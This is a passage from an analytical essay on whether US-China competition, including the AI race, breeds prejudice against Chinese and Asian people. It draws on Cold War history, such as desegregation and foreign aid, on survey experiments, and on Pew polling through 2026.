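Much of the violence in the report also had little to do with Japan. In Sacramento County, a deputy sheriff classified 35 of 80 crimes involving Southeast Asian refugees in 1983 as racially motivated. In several cities, refugees had moved into poor neighborhoods where they competed for housing and jobs. Residents who resented them could turn violent without any anger over the trade deficit. Even so, prejudice against the Japanese could get a Chinese American killed. The sociologist Russell Jeung refers to this risk in New America's essay when he says that "American foreign policy in Asia is American domestic policy for Asians."

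### Why Japan's rise did not lead to mass exclusion

Congress responded to competition from Japan mostly with trade measures. The Senate passed a resolution in March 1985 demanding retaliation unless Japan opened its markets, and members introduced several bills to restrict trade. In 1987 the Reagan administration put tariffs on Japanese electronics in a dispute over semiconductors. No serious politician proposed removing Japanese Americans from their homes or closing universities to students from Japan.

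Several things limited the hostility. Japan was an ally that hosted American troops, so officials had no reason to treat its citizens as possible spies for an enemy army. Its companies were opening factories in the United States, and governors competed for them. Japanese Americans could vote, and by then some served in Congress, including Robert Matsui and Norman Mineta, whom the government had imprisoned as children in the 1940s. Matsui demanded the removal of the display in Flint.

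In August 1988, President Reagan signed two laws within two weeks. In the first, the government apologized for holding people of Japanese ancestry in wartime camps and promised $20,000 to each survivor. The second, aimed mainly at Japan, strengthened the government's powers to retaliate against unfair trade. A government could evidently confront Japan over trade while admitting that it had wronged people of Japanese ancestry.

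This is encouraging for anyone worried about the AI race, but the comparison with Japan is limited. The prejudices are similar. *Yellow Techno-Peril* finds the image of Asians as machine-like in talk about China, and that image was already attached to Japan in the 1980s. But Japan was an American ally and China is not, so Americans who lost jobs to Toyota did not also have to fear that its engineers were helping to build weapons aimed at the United States.

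### Desegregation and the opinion of the world

The best evidence that rivalry can widen concern comes from the American civil rights movement. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak 1988) argued that competition with the Soviet Union gave Washington a strong reason to oppose racial segregation. Dudziak later expanded the argument in the book *Cold War Civil Rights*.

After 1945 the United States wanted newly independent countries in Asia and Africa to side with it. Newspapers in those countries reported that American states kept Black children out of white schools, and Soviet writers eagerly repeated the stories. American diplomats found the stories hard to answer because they were often true. Segregation also affected foreign officials visiting Washington, D.C. Staff sometimes refused dark-skinned officials a meal or a hotel room because they took them for Black Americans, but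 welcomed them once they proved they were foreigners.

At first the State Department tried to manage the country's image. An American official in Burma wrote a newspaper article that cited more than fifty Black professors but didn't mention segregation. The department also sent Black speakers abroad, including Max Yergan, who told Nigerians in 1952 that Black Americans had rejected communism. A local paper replied that two world wars had brought Africans and Black Americans "no dramatic changes in status". A government report that year admitted that efforts to counter Communist propaganda about race had not fully succeeded.

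Changing the law seemed likely to work better, but Southern members of Congress blocked civil rights bills, so the Justice Department turned to the courts. Beginning in 1948, it filed briefs in cases to which the government was not a party, or sided with Black plaintiffs against a federal agency. It told the justices how segregation was hurting the country abroad. In a case about railroad dining cars, its lawyers quoted Soviet and Polish diplomats at the United Nations and an article from the Soviet journal *The Bolshevik*.

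The Justice Department filed the most important brief in December 1952, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case over segregated public schools. It wrote that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly nations doubt America's commitment to democracy. The brief then gave nearly two pages to a statement by Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who said that the damage to foreign relations had grown over the previous six years and that foreigners singled out school segregation for criticism.

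The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools on May 17, 1954. Within an hour, the government's Voice of America radio service was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe. The American consul in Dakar reported that school segregation had done more than anything else to lower American prestige among Africans there. A city council in Brazil passed a motion celebrating the decision.

### How much did the Cold War really do for civil rights?

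Dudziak shows convincingly that officials worried about foreign opinion and told the Court so. It is harder to show that this worry changed the result. The justices did not mention the Cold War in their opinion, and Dudziak explicitly avoids claiming that it determined their votes. She also says Truman's government had moral reasons to act and faced political pressure from Black Americans, whose votes he needed. Lawyers at the NAACP, the leading civil rights organization, had spent years building the cases.

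The historian Barton Bernstein doubted that the briefs represented a deliberate policy. In his account, a few committed lawyers in the Justice Department wrote them and the administration went along. Dudziak replies that the attorney general personally signed the first brief, which was unusual, and that Truman boasted about it to voters in Harlem. This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody senior cared, though a president can take credit for a brief for reasons unrelated to Africa.

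A more damaging objection, from Briker and Driver's *Brown and Red*, is that segregationists also used the Cold War. They said that integration was a product of communist ideas about central power, that racial conflict would help Moscow, and that civil rights activists had Communist ties. Briker and Driver argue that many segregationists believed these claims. Robert Patterson founded the first white Citizens' Council to resist integration, which he called a "communistic disease". Both sides drew arguments from the rivalry, so its net effect is uncertain.

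The government also punished people who appealed to foreign opinion without its permission. In 1951 William Patterson, a Black activist unrelated to the segregationist, submitted a petition in Paris that accused the United States of genocide against Black Americans, and the State Department took away his passport. An NAACP lawyer could safely say that desegregation would help defeat communism. In a passage quoted by Dickinson College, Dudziak notes that this argument gave activists leverage and protected them from accusations of disloyalty. But it did not help people whom officials already considered disloyal.

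The legal scholar Derrick Bell had already proposed that white Americans supported desegregation when it served their own interests, and Dudziak presents her research as support for this view. In *Brown as an Anticommunist Decision*, Bell attributes the ruling and other postwar civil rights policies to Cold War concerns, while agreeing that progress would have come even without *Brown*. If Bell is right, Washington's concern for Black Americans depended partly on foreign opinion, which hardly makes it moral concern. But a child admitted to a better school benefits whatever the government's motive, and the ruling remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed.

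Black Americans were citizens, so *Brown* is only indirect evidence about foreigners. Immigration law is more direct evidence. Truman and Kennedy both complained that quotas based on national origin insulted countries whose friendship America wanted, and in 1965 Congress abolished the quotas, along with the last special barriers against Asians. Here too the rivalry was one cause among many, since the children and grandchildren of European immigrants had been pressing for the change for years.

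### Sputnik and the 1958 education act

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans concluded they were falling behind in technology, much as some did when DeepSeek released R1. Less than a year later, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorized about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

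Most of the benefit went to Americans, so the act mainly shows that alarm about a rival can lead a country to invest in its own people. The language funding is more relevant to concern for foreigners. It paid for university centers where students learned Russian, Chinese, Arabic and other languages that few Americans spoke. Congress wanted experts for the Cold War. Students could also use their Russian to read literature, but it would be a stretch to credit the act with making Americans care more about Russians. The act also reflected some of the period's suspicion, since students who took the money had to swear that they did not support any group seeking to overthrow the government. Several universities refused to take part, and Congress dropped that requirement in 1962.

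In January 1958, however, soon after Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange students, scholars and performers. Only a few dozen students a year went in each direction, and both sides watched their guests closely. Still, American officials accepted Soviet researchers at American universities during a panic over Soviet technology, because they expected to learn something from the exchange.

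### Who received aid, and who paid for the rivalry

Cold War competition almost certainly increased American foreign aid. Between 1948 and 1952 the Marshall Plan sent about $13 billion to Western Europe, partly to keep voters there from turning to Communist parties. Truman offered technical help to poorer countries in 1949, and in 1961 Kennedy created the Agency for International Development and the Peace Corps. Kennedy said in his inaugural address that America would help the poor "because it is right", not because Communists were competing for them. He probably denied the Cold War motive because it was so plausible.

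Cold War aid followed strategy more than need. South Korea, Taiwan and South Vietnam received far more per person than many countries that were just as poor. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, stole on an enormous scale but kept receiving American support because he opposed communism. In 1956, when Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was dealing with both camps, the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later financed it. Egyptians got the dam because both powers wanted their government's friendship. After the Soviet collapse, American aid fell to about 0.1 percent of national income by the late 1990s. Pressure to cut the budget deficit contributed, but the timing suggests that much of the earlier generosity had depended on the rivalry.

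People in other poor countries fared much worse. The wars in Korea and Vietnam each killed well over a million people, many of them civilians. American aircraft dropped more than two million tons of bombs on Laos, although the United States was not formally at war with it. In Guatemala, security forces that the United States had armed and trained carried out most of the killings in a civil war that left some 200,000 people dead or missing. The Soviet war in Afghanistan killed perhaps a million Afghans.

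Many of these wars had local causes and might have happened anyway, but the superpowers made them longer and deadlier by supplying weapons and money. They did so partly because fighting each other directly could have led to nuclear war. This is the clearest sign in the Cold War of governments putting less weight on foreign lives. It didn't require the American public to hate Laotians, and few Americans ever thought about them.

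The United States also took in more than 700,000 refugees from Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in the decade after South Vietnam fell in 1975, more than all the other countries of permanent resettlement combined, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. The public was much less welcoming than the government. In a 1980 poll in nine American cities, only 21 percent of people thought Indochinese refugees should be encouraged to move into their community. Politicians felt some responsibility for former allies, and people fleeing communism were also useful to them as evidence against it.

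### When a rival needs other people's approval

American policy usually became more generous when the government wanted something from people who could refuse. Asian and African governments could side with Moscow, vote against Washington at the United Nations, or stay neutral. They also cared about racism, which many of their people had experienced under colonial rule. Washington therefore had a reason to address racism at home. Laotian villagers, by contrast, could do little to help or hurt the American position, so Washington didn't need to win them over.

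Foreign disapproval led to reform only when the critics cared about the particular injustice and changing it looked more promising than explaining it away, which the State Department had tried first. Even then, the people who gained were rarely citizens of the rival country. Foreign newspapers wrote constantly about American segregation, but no African government made its friendship with the United States depend on the treatment of Qian Xuesen.

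### Competing to supply the world's AI

The United States and China are again competing for third countries, this time as suppliers of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in 2025 that America had to win the race to spread its technology as well as the race to invent it. China is trying to win the race to spread AI with models that *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes as "cheap, open-weight, and diplomatically exportable".

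China's effort to spread its AI abroad seems to be working. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have built more than 150,000 versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, compared with 83,000 for Google's. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) had warned that cheaper Chinese systems could become the default in much of the developing world. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new global organization for AI cooperation, while leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models.

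Washington has responded with a program to export the whole American technology stack, from chips to software. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer of 2026. The government may offer the winners financing, diplomatic support and faster export licenses, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Microsoft has also committed about $50 billion to AI infrastructure across poorer countries by 2030, according to Ratna's *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*.

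This kind of competition can help people. In Uganda, developers built Sunflower, a model for local languages, on Qwen. For newer work they switched to Google's open-weight Gemma, which runs on phones and can be trained to handle speech, which is especially useful where many people cannot read. Ugandans could choose between two good free products because Chinese and American companies both wanted users. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, adds that India and the Gulf states now offer alternatives, which should strengthen buyers' position.

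The benefits may still go mainly to the countries that the rivals most want to win over. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* finds that a disproportionate share of American and Chinese AI investment in Africa goes to six countries that are better prepared to use it: Mauritius, South Africa, Nigeria, Rwanda, Kenya and Egypt. Businesses would favor those countries even without a rivalry, so the pattern doesn't necessarily reflect political motives like those behind Cold War aid. But people in Chad or Burundi are getting little from the investment. The American program is also aimed at what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls "trusted partners", so it could leave out a country that Washington distrusts, however great that country's need.

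The incentive to behave well is weaker than it was in 1952, because people can use a product without approving of its maker. Munga warns against reading the popularity of Chinese models as a choice of China over America, since developers care about cost and what they can build. If Ugandans prefer Gemma, it is because of its speech features. Google learns from this to improve those features, but officials in Washington learn nothing about how to treat foreigners.

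Diplomacy gives governments more reason to seek approval. At a United Nations meeting in May 2026, a Chinese vice minister promoted Beijing's approach to governing AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) calls this an offensive. Lawfare carried a similar warning that if the United States does not help poorer countries develop AI, China and Russia will shape the rules they adopt. Both arguments give the United States a selfish reason to train engineers in poorer countries and listen to governments it might otherwise ignore.

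So far, the competition gives American officials a reason to be generous to Kenya but hardly any reason to be fair to Chinese people. In the early Cold War, Africans and Asians identified with the Black Americans whom segregation humiliated. A developer in Kampala who needs a cheap model has no similar reason to care whether an American university turned away a student from Wuhan. That could change if visa rules written for Chinese researchers began to affect Indians, Nigerians or Malaysians of Chinese descent, whose governments the United States is courting.

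## Does hearing about the rivalry change how Americans and Chinese judge each other?

Since 2020, social scientists have run at least a dozen randomized experiments on how Americans and Chinese people respond to messages about the other country. None of those described here tested messages about the AI race. The closest in subject is a 2023 experiment in which Americans read that China had become the top threat to their country's technological competitiveness. Others used messages about spying, national decline or the coronavirus. Their results differ enough that the likely effect of an AI race depends on which of these it most resembles.

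### Job applicants and spy stories

In *Collateral Damage*, published in The Diplomat, researchers describe their hiring study of about 2,000 Americans. Participants read several short texts about world events. The researchers varied the last text, which covered Chinese espionage in the United States, economic rivalry between the two countries, the Chinese government's regulation of religion, or another topic involving China. Participants then rated 18 fictitious applicants for an entry-level job. All the applicants were born in the United States, and each had a name, a photograph and a set of qualifications. The job was marketing analyst in one experiment, IT specialist at a government contractor in another, and history teacher in a third.

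People who had read about espionage rated Chinese American applicants lower on qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness when the job was in marketing or IT, but not when it was teaching history. Reading about China's domestic policies did not affect the ratings. The researchers call the bias limited in size and scope but don't give a figure for it. They also don't report how reading about economic rivalry affected the ratings, which would have been the most useful result for predicting the effects of an AI race.

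In *How does the perception of China impact Americans' attitudes towards Asian Americans*, Francis-Tan describes what appears to be the same research and concludes that the results fit statistical discrimination better than racial prejudice. In statistical discrimination, an employer who knows little about an applicant relies on beliefs about the average member of the applicant's group. The pattern across jobs supports this conclusion, because the lower ratings appeared only for jobs where an employee might have access to something worth stealing. Someone who simply disliked Chinese Americans would presumably also not want one teaching American history.

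Other details fit this explanation less well. The espionage text also lowered ratings of Russian Americans, although it was about China. A story about spies is also an odd reason to think an applicant is less friendly, since a spy would try to seem friendly. The text may have made people suspicious of anyone they associated with a hostile country. Under either explanation, an applicant who loses a job offer this way loses it because of ancestry.

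### Is it enough to say that America is falling behind?

Much race framing warns only that the United States is losing ground, without accusing anyone of spying. In 2021 Ralston, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, tested such a warning on more than 1,200 Americans. Some read that their country was in decline relative to China, with evidence about the economy, military strength or prestige. These texts blamed nobody for the decline. A control group read nothing about decline.

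Readers of the text about China's military rise scored four percent higher than the control group on a scale of resentment toward Asian Americans. Ralston calls the effects modest and expects harsher talk to do more damage. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and some harsh messages about China have had no measurable effect.

*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* examines transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and finds that both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often emphasized threats to the United States, while CNN focused more on threats to other countries, international institutions and populations. In an experiment, the target of the threat didn't matter, and both kinds of story increased support for hawkish policies and resentment toward Asian Americans, especially among Republicans.

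A foreign threat can evidently make people think worse of their neighbors even when they don't feel personally endangered. Presenting the AI race as a defense of democracies everywhere may therefore cause as much prejudice against Asian Americans as presenting it as a defense of the United States.

### "China" or "the Chinese government"

A change of wording may make more difference. In June 2025 the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, worked with the National Opinion Research Center to survey more than 2,000 adults. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reports an experiment within that survey. Respondents read an invented news article that blamed intellectual property theft on either "China" or the "Chinese government".

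Among people who read about the Chinese government, 28 percent had a very favorable opinion of legal immigrants from China, compared with 14 percent of those who read about China. In the first group, 21 percent considered people of Chinese descent much more loyal to the United States than to China, compared with 11 percent in the second.

These are large differences for such a small edit, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The figures cover only the most positive answer to each question, so many people may have moved only from "very" to "somewhat" favorable. Collitt and colleagues also report no comparison group that read neither article, so "China" could have made readers colder, or "Chinese government" could have made them warmer by reminding them that immigrants had left that government behind. The result would show that the usual way of talking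 about the rivalry causes harm only if "China" made readers colder.

Tan and Tao (2024), in *COVID-19, Perceived Foreign Interference, and Anti-Chinese Sentiment*, analyzed answers from 544 Australians and 597 Americans who took surveys in both 2021 and 2022. In 2022, some participants read that some people said the Chinese government had tried to extend its influence through its ties to the local Chinese community. Everyone then rated how trustworthy Chinese Australians or Chinese Americans were, from 1 to 5.

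In Australia, the message lowered average trust in the community from 3.37 to 3.13. In the United States, the average fell from 3.52 to 3.38, a difference that chance alone would produce about 8 times in 100. Most researchers want that figure below 5, so the American result is suggestive at best. The message also came close to accusing the community itself, so a small drop in trust is hardly surprising.

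The content of AI warnings therefore matters. A speech about Chinese engineers carrying secrets home from American laboratories gives listeners a reason to suspect a colleague, while a speech about Chinese data centers does not.

### When blaming China had no effect

The pandemic seemed an ideal case for spillover prejudice because the virus was deadly and came from China, and the president called it the "Chinese virus". In May 2020 a political scientist tested for this prejudice in a national sample of 1,852 white, Black and Hispanic Americans. One group read about the spread of the coronavirus in the United States. Another read the same text with an added note that the virus came from China. A control group read about sales of pet products. The researcher had preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome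 result.

Neither coronavirus text changed attitudes toward Chinese Americans or Asian Americans on any of the survey's measures, which covered favorability, stereotypes, resentment and policies affecting minorities. The texts didn't increase support for a harder line against China either. Republicans and people who believed that racial differences are fixed responded no differently from other respondents.

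Tan and Tao's 2021 survey had a similar result with a more pointed message. Some participants read that the Chinese government had made the pandemic worse by covering up the virus for months. Americans who read this rated temporary residents from China, such as students, at 55.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 55.5 among those who did not. Ratings of citizens and permanent residents of Chinese heritage were, if anything, slightly warmer among those who read the message, at 72.0 compared with 70.3.

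These results may mean that feelings about Asian Americans are stable and that a paragraph can't shift them. They may also mean that participants already knew where the virus came from. By May 2020, even the control group, who read a few lines about pet products, had been hearing the "Chinese virus" story for months. Experiments on the AI race would face the same difficulty, because their control groups would already have heard about the rivalry.

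The 2020 experiment may also have been too small. It had a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) But Tan and Tao's American result, from the message about Beijing's influence, works out to only about 0.15. The failure to find an effect rules out a large effect, but not the modest ones that other researchers report.

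Stories of espionage and secret influence also differ in content from stories about a cover-up in Wuhan, because they suggest that some people nearby are not what they seem. That would explain why the spy stories had an effect and the virus stories did not. It doesn't explain Ralston's result, since military decline doesn't implicate anyone nearby either.

### The same man in Beijing, Tokyo and New York

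Most of these experiments concern Americans of Chinese or Asian descent, but He and Xie (2022), in *The moral filter of patriotic prejudice*, tested how Americans judge someone in China. In May 2021 they showed each of about 4,000 Americans a photograph of a man who looked happy, neutral or angry. A short description placed him in Beijing, Tokyo or New York and gave his job as janitor, computer programmer or doctor. The same Peking University professor posed for all the photographs.

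On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the man's trustworthiness at 5.12 when he lived in New York, 5.10 in Tokyo and 4.79 in Beijing. The gap of about a third of a point is real but not enormous. They also rated him less moral in Beijing, by a similar margin, and the differences in competence and warmth were smaller. His facial expression affected the ratings more than where he lived.

Later in the survey, participants said how much they thought China threatened the United States in six areas, from the economy to the American way of life. The third of participants who saw the least threat rated the man 0.19 points less trustworthy in Beijing than in New York. Among the third who saw the most, the gap was 0.54 points. Threat theory predicts this pattern, but He and Xie measured people's sense of threat without varying it, so the distrust may have come first.

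The almost identical ratings for New York and Tokyo might mean that Americans reserve their suspicion for people in China. Or Americans might regard all East Asians with some suspicion and people in China with a little more. The experiment can't show which is true because it included no white or Black man for comparison. Voting patterns suggest that the answer varies by place. In counties that voted heavily for Trump in 2016, people gave all three versions of the man lower ratings and hardly distinguished among them. In heavily Democratic counties, people rated all three versions higher, but rated the man lower if he lived in Beijing than if he lived elsewhere. Liberal Americans may be less likely to confuse a Chinese American with a citizen of China, but that doesn't help people living in China.

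### Would you fund this proposal?

Another experiment tested people whose judgments help decide which research gets public money. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked scientists and policy experts to judge a fictional research proposal to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US basic science. The proposal had passed peer review, was unclassified and fell outside export controls. The researchers varied its field (batteries, biotechnology, robotics or environmental science) and whether the foreign partner was in Germany or China.

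The 7,154 scientists had published recently and worked in the United States. Only about 4.5 percent of those invited completed the survey, so they may not be typical. The low response rate can't explain a gap between the groups, though, because the researchers formed them at random. The 1,249 policy experts were current and former officials, think tank staff and scholars of international relations. Each person could approve the proposal, approve it with extra safeguards, or reject it.

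| Answer | Scientists, German partner | Scientists, Chinese partner | Policy experts, German partner | Policy experts, Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it | 47.5% | 29.7% | 68.2% | 27.6% |
| Fund it with conditions | 50.9% | 65.8% | 29.6% | 59.8% |
| Do not fund it | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 12.6% |

Furnas and colleagues found that 28 percent of the policy experts approved the Chinese collaboration without conditions, but the share varied by profession. It was 34 percent among the 768 academics, 18 percent among the 227 people from think tanks, and 16 percent among the 254 current and former officials.

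Outright refusal was rare, however. About 95 percent of scientists and 87 percent of policy experts would have funded the Chinese collaboration in some form. The scientists most often wanted assurances that the partner had no military affiliation (53 percent) and that nobody could use the research for surveillance (49 percent). Only around 35 percent wanted such assurances from German partners.

A safeguard can still hinder research. A young scientist choosing between a partner in China and one in Munich may pick the one in Munich to avoid the paperwork, even though no official has refused anything. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* suggests that the extra caution may amount to "a tax on discovery itself". We can't estimate the size of this effect from the experiment, because the proposals were imaginary and real panels deliberate under rules.

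The survey also can't show that the rivalry made attitudes worse, because Furnas and colleagues have no comparable survey from, say, 2010. Germany is an unusually favorable comparison, since it is a close ally with excellent science. India or Brazil might also have done worse than Germany, in which case some of the gap would reflect a general preference for allies and familiar institutions. The survey also introduced the question by mentioning concerns about foreign influence. Everyone saw this, so it can't have created the gap by itself, but it may have made people more cautious.

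### Prejudice, or a judgment about a state?

A reviewer could hesitate over a Chinese partner without thinking less of Chinese people. The Communist Party has strong control over Chinese institutions, and a scientist in Shanghai may be unable to refuse a request from the army. A reviewer could therefore reasonably ask about military ties, and could ask the same question of a white American working at the same laboratory.

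Furnas and colleagues favor this kind of explanation, calling the pattern "a broadly geopolitical response rather than group-based bias". Scientists of Asian background showed the same gap as others, and so did scientists who had worked with colleagues in China, who should have been less likely to act out of unfamiliarity.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The category "Asian" includes people with roots in India, Japan and Taiwan, whose governments have their own quarrels with Beijing. Chinese American scientists might instead be cautious because they have watched federal investigators pursue colleagues over ties to China. Furnas and colleagues offer the consistency across fields as evidence against bias, but it could also be evidence of bias. A reviewer who was weighing the risk of military use should worry much more about robotics than about environmental science. Policy experts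 did treat environmental projects more leniently, but their unconditional support still fell from 76 percent with a German partner to 39 percent with a Chinese one. They seem to have relied more on a rule of thumb about China than on an assessment of the project.

What people told He and Xie is even harder to defend. The Party's control of research institutes is no reason to think that a janitor in Beijing is less moral than an otherwise identical janitor in Tokyo. Some participants may have thought that living under an authoritarian government makes people less honest, but that belief is itself a generalization about more than a billion people.

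A study could separate the explanations by varying ancestry and location independently. Reviewers could judge a German scientist working in Beijing and a Chinese scientist working in Berlin. If they object mainly to the laboratory in Beijing, institutions are the likelier explanation. If they hesitate over the scientist in Berlin, the person's origin bothers them.

An experiment in 22 democracies in early 2022 did something similar for immigration. More than 46,000 people chose between pairs of applicants for permanent residence. The researchers selected the applicants' home countries so that people from the rival country and the friendlier one were similar in appearance and culture. Participants strongly preferred applicants from friendlier countries, by enough to outweigh any preference for people who resembled themselves. Russia invaded Ukraine while the survey was running, and in the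 countries where participants chose between Russians and Ukrainians, the bias in favor of Ukrainians over Russians grew sharply.

Rivalry can affect how people judge individuals even when there is no racial difference between them. Such judgments can still be unfair, since a Russian nurse applying for residence in Spain had no part in the invasion of Ukraine. Much of the evidence seems to fit prejudice based on nationality better than it fits either racism or a sober assessment of institutions.

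Race still plays some part in American views of China. In *"Red China" and the "Yellow Peril"*, Gries (2014) used a 2011 national survey to examine why conservatives felt much cooler toward China than liberals did. Conservatives were also somewhat cooler toward East Asia's democracies, which Gries attributes partly to prejudice. But the gap over China was much wider, and dislike of communism explained more of it. That finding doesn't show how much prejudice the two groups might share.

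### Does the prejudice come first?

Prejudice may cause the sense of threat, rather than the other way around. In *What Racial Bias Has To Do With War*, Medenica and Ebner studied white Americans' answers to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. They used its "racial resentment" scale, which measures negative views of Black Americans, such as doubts about their work ethic.

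In 2012, 28 percent of white respondents considered China a major military threat. Racially resentful people were 36 percentage points more likely to do so than other white respondents. By 2016, the overall share had risen to 45 percent, and the difference had shrunk to 20 points. The estimates adjust for education, income, party, ideology and several other characteristics.

News about China's military is unlikely to have made people think worse of Black Americans, so the threat probably didn't cause the racial attitudes in this case. Another trait could still cause both these attitudes and the fear of China. For example, people who see the world as a competition between groups might resent minorities at home and fear rivals abroad. Medenica and Ebner adjusted for authoritarian leanings and white ethnocentrism, which should capture part of this, but a survey can't adjust for everything.

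Between 2012 and 2016, more Americans came to see China as a threat, and racial attitudes became a weaker predictor of who did. Fear of China had spread beyond the people most inclined to it. If the AI race persuades still more Americans that China is dangerous, many of them will have no particular racial hostility, and researchers don't know whether they will develop any.

Seeing China as a threat and feeling resentment can each increase the other, and Medenica and Ebner describe "a vicious cycle". The experiments show that stories about China can increase resentment, at least briefly. The surveys suggest that resentful people were readier to see a threat to begin with. In an AI race, the observed link between fearing China and disliking Chinese people will therefore exaggerate how much the fear causes the dislike.

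### Does a threat from China unite Americans?

In September 2023, researchers tested whether a common enemy would bring Americans closer together. Their sample was 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Some read a warning, drawn from real intelligence reports, that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War. According to the text, China was building a world-class military, using its intelligence services to steal information, and subsidizing its companies. The researchers attributed the warning to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A control group read no warning.

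The warning increased support for more military spending, less trade with China, limits on scientific exchange and financial support for strategic industries. The estimated effect was positive among supporters of both parties for all four policies, whichever of the three messengers gave the warning. A 2019 experiment with a similar text had suggested that a warning from Trump would drive the parties further apart. By 2023 the parties agreed much more about China, which may be why the messenger no longer mattered.

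Biden's warning increased support for restricting scientific exchange especially among Democrats, who had been less keen on restrictions than Republicans, and so narrowed the gap between the parties. Democrats may have taken the warning more seriously from a Democratic president because their party is usually softer on foreign policy. This is worrying for Chinese researchers because the voters most likely to defend them became more willing to restrict exchange.

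Yet the researchers found that the warning did not make Democrats and Republicans feel warmer toward each other, trust each other more, think better of each other's character, or become more willing to mix socially. It also did not make people significantly more likely to say that China was a threat. Most already thought so, and the warning seems to have made them more willing to act on that belief.

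The agreement on policy may not have lasted. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) describes American views on competition with China as diverging. Americans who agree on policy may also still judge people differently. In *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, threat stories raised resentment toward Asian Americans most among Republicans.

### How Chinese people judge Americans

Researchers have studied Chinese views of Americans much less than American views of Chinese people. In *Race, Anti-Americanism, and US-China Rivalry*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in China. Participants evaluated invented people whose characteristics varied at random, which made it possible to measure the effect of each characteristic separately. They viewed foreigners less favorably than fellow Chinese, and Americans least favorably of all. A foreigner's race made little difference.

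That changed when participants first saw prompts about the United States. *Geopolitics, Race, and Anti-Americanism in China*, an earlier account by Gruffydd-Jones, describes the prompts as about tensions between the two countries. People who saw them became significantly more negative toward Americans living in China, and toward White and Black people there, compared with other races.

This spillover prejudice resembles the American kind. A White teacher in Chengdu may be Polish and a Black student Ghanaian, but both match many Chinese people's image of an American. The result also bears on whether prejudice comes before political tension. Race hardly mattered to these participants until somebody reminded them of the rivalry, so at least in China, tension seems able to make race matter.

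Hostility on one side can also increase hostility on the other. In *Anti-Asian Racism and the Rise of Hawkish Mass Opinion in China*, Kim found that Chinese state media presented attacks on Asian Americans during the pandemic as evidence that American foreign policy is racially motivated and that American democracy is failing. In a nationwide experiment in China, such coverage strengthened nationalist feelings and a racial view of the conflict. Kim concludes that these feelings in turn increased support for hawkish policies toward the United States, though this is less certain because Kim could randomly assign the coverage but not the feelings.

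Soviet writers used American segregation in a similar way in the 1950s, and their stories gave Washington a reason to reform. Chinese coverage of anti-Asian violence could embarrass American officials in the same way. But its main audience is in China, where it gives people a reason to want a tougher government. The attacks took place, so even accurate reports can have this effect.

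## Has the AI race turned public opinion against China?

Americans' opinion of China has improved even as politicians and executives have talked more about the AI race. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In March 2026, 27 percent of Americans had a favorable view of China, up from 14 percent in 2023. The share calling China an enemy, rather than a competitor or a partner, fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in January 2026. In experiments, stories about Chinese spies or military power can make Americans slightly more hostile, but if race framing had done the same to the whole country, opinion of China should have worsened.

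| Pew survey | Favorable view of China | Call China an enemy | Republicans who say "enemy" | Democrats who say "enemy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 21% | 34% | 53% | 20% |
| Spring 2022 | 16% | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Spring 2023 | 14% | 38% | 53% | 27% |
| Spring 2024 | 16% | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| Spring 2025 | 21% | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| Early 2026 | 27% | 28% | 44% | 14% |

Pew's polling fits poorly with the idea that talk of an AI race breeds hostility. Its spring 2025 survey came shortly after the alarm over DeepSeek's R1, yet the share of Americans who called China an enemy was nine points lower than a year before. That share fell another five points after the White House published *Winning the Race*.

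The earlier rise, from 25 percent in spring 2022 to 42 percent in spring 2024, fits the theory better, because the chip controls and ChatGPT both came in those years. But so did the spy balloon, and the share had already been 35 percent in January 2022. It fell ten points by that spring, perhaps because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and seemed the more obvious enemy, in which case people's answers partly depend on what else is in the news.

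Americans remained less hostile to China than before in surveys from later in 2026. In July, they rated China at 39 on a "thermometer" from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from 26 in 2024, according to *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026). *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) reports that feelings on a similar Pew thermometer in September were warmer than in 2021, though still cold overall. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues against confrontation with Beijing, cites Gallup polls in which China's favorability rose 19 points between 2023 and 2026.

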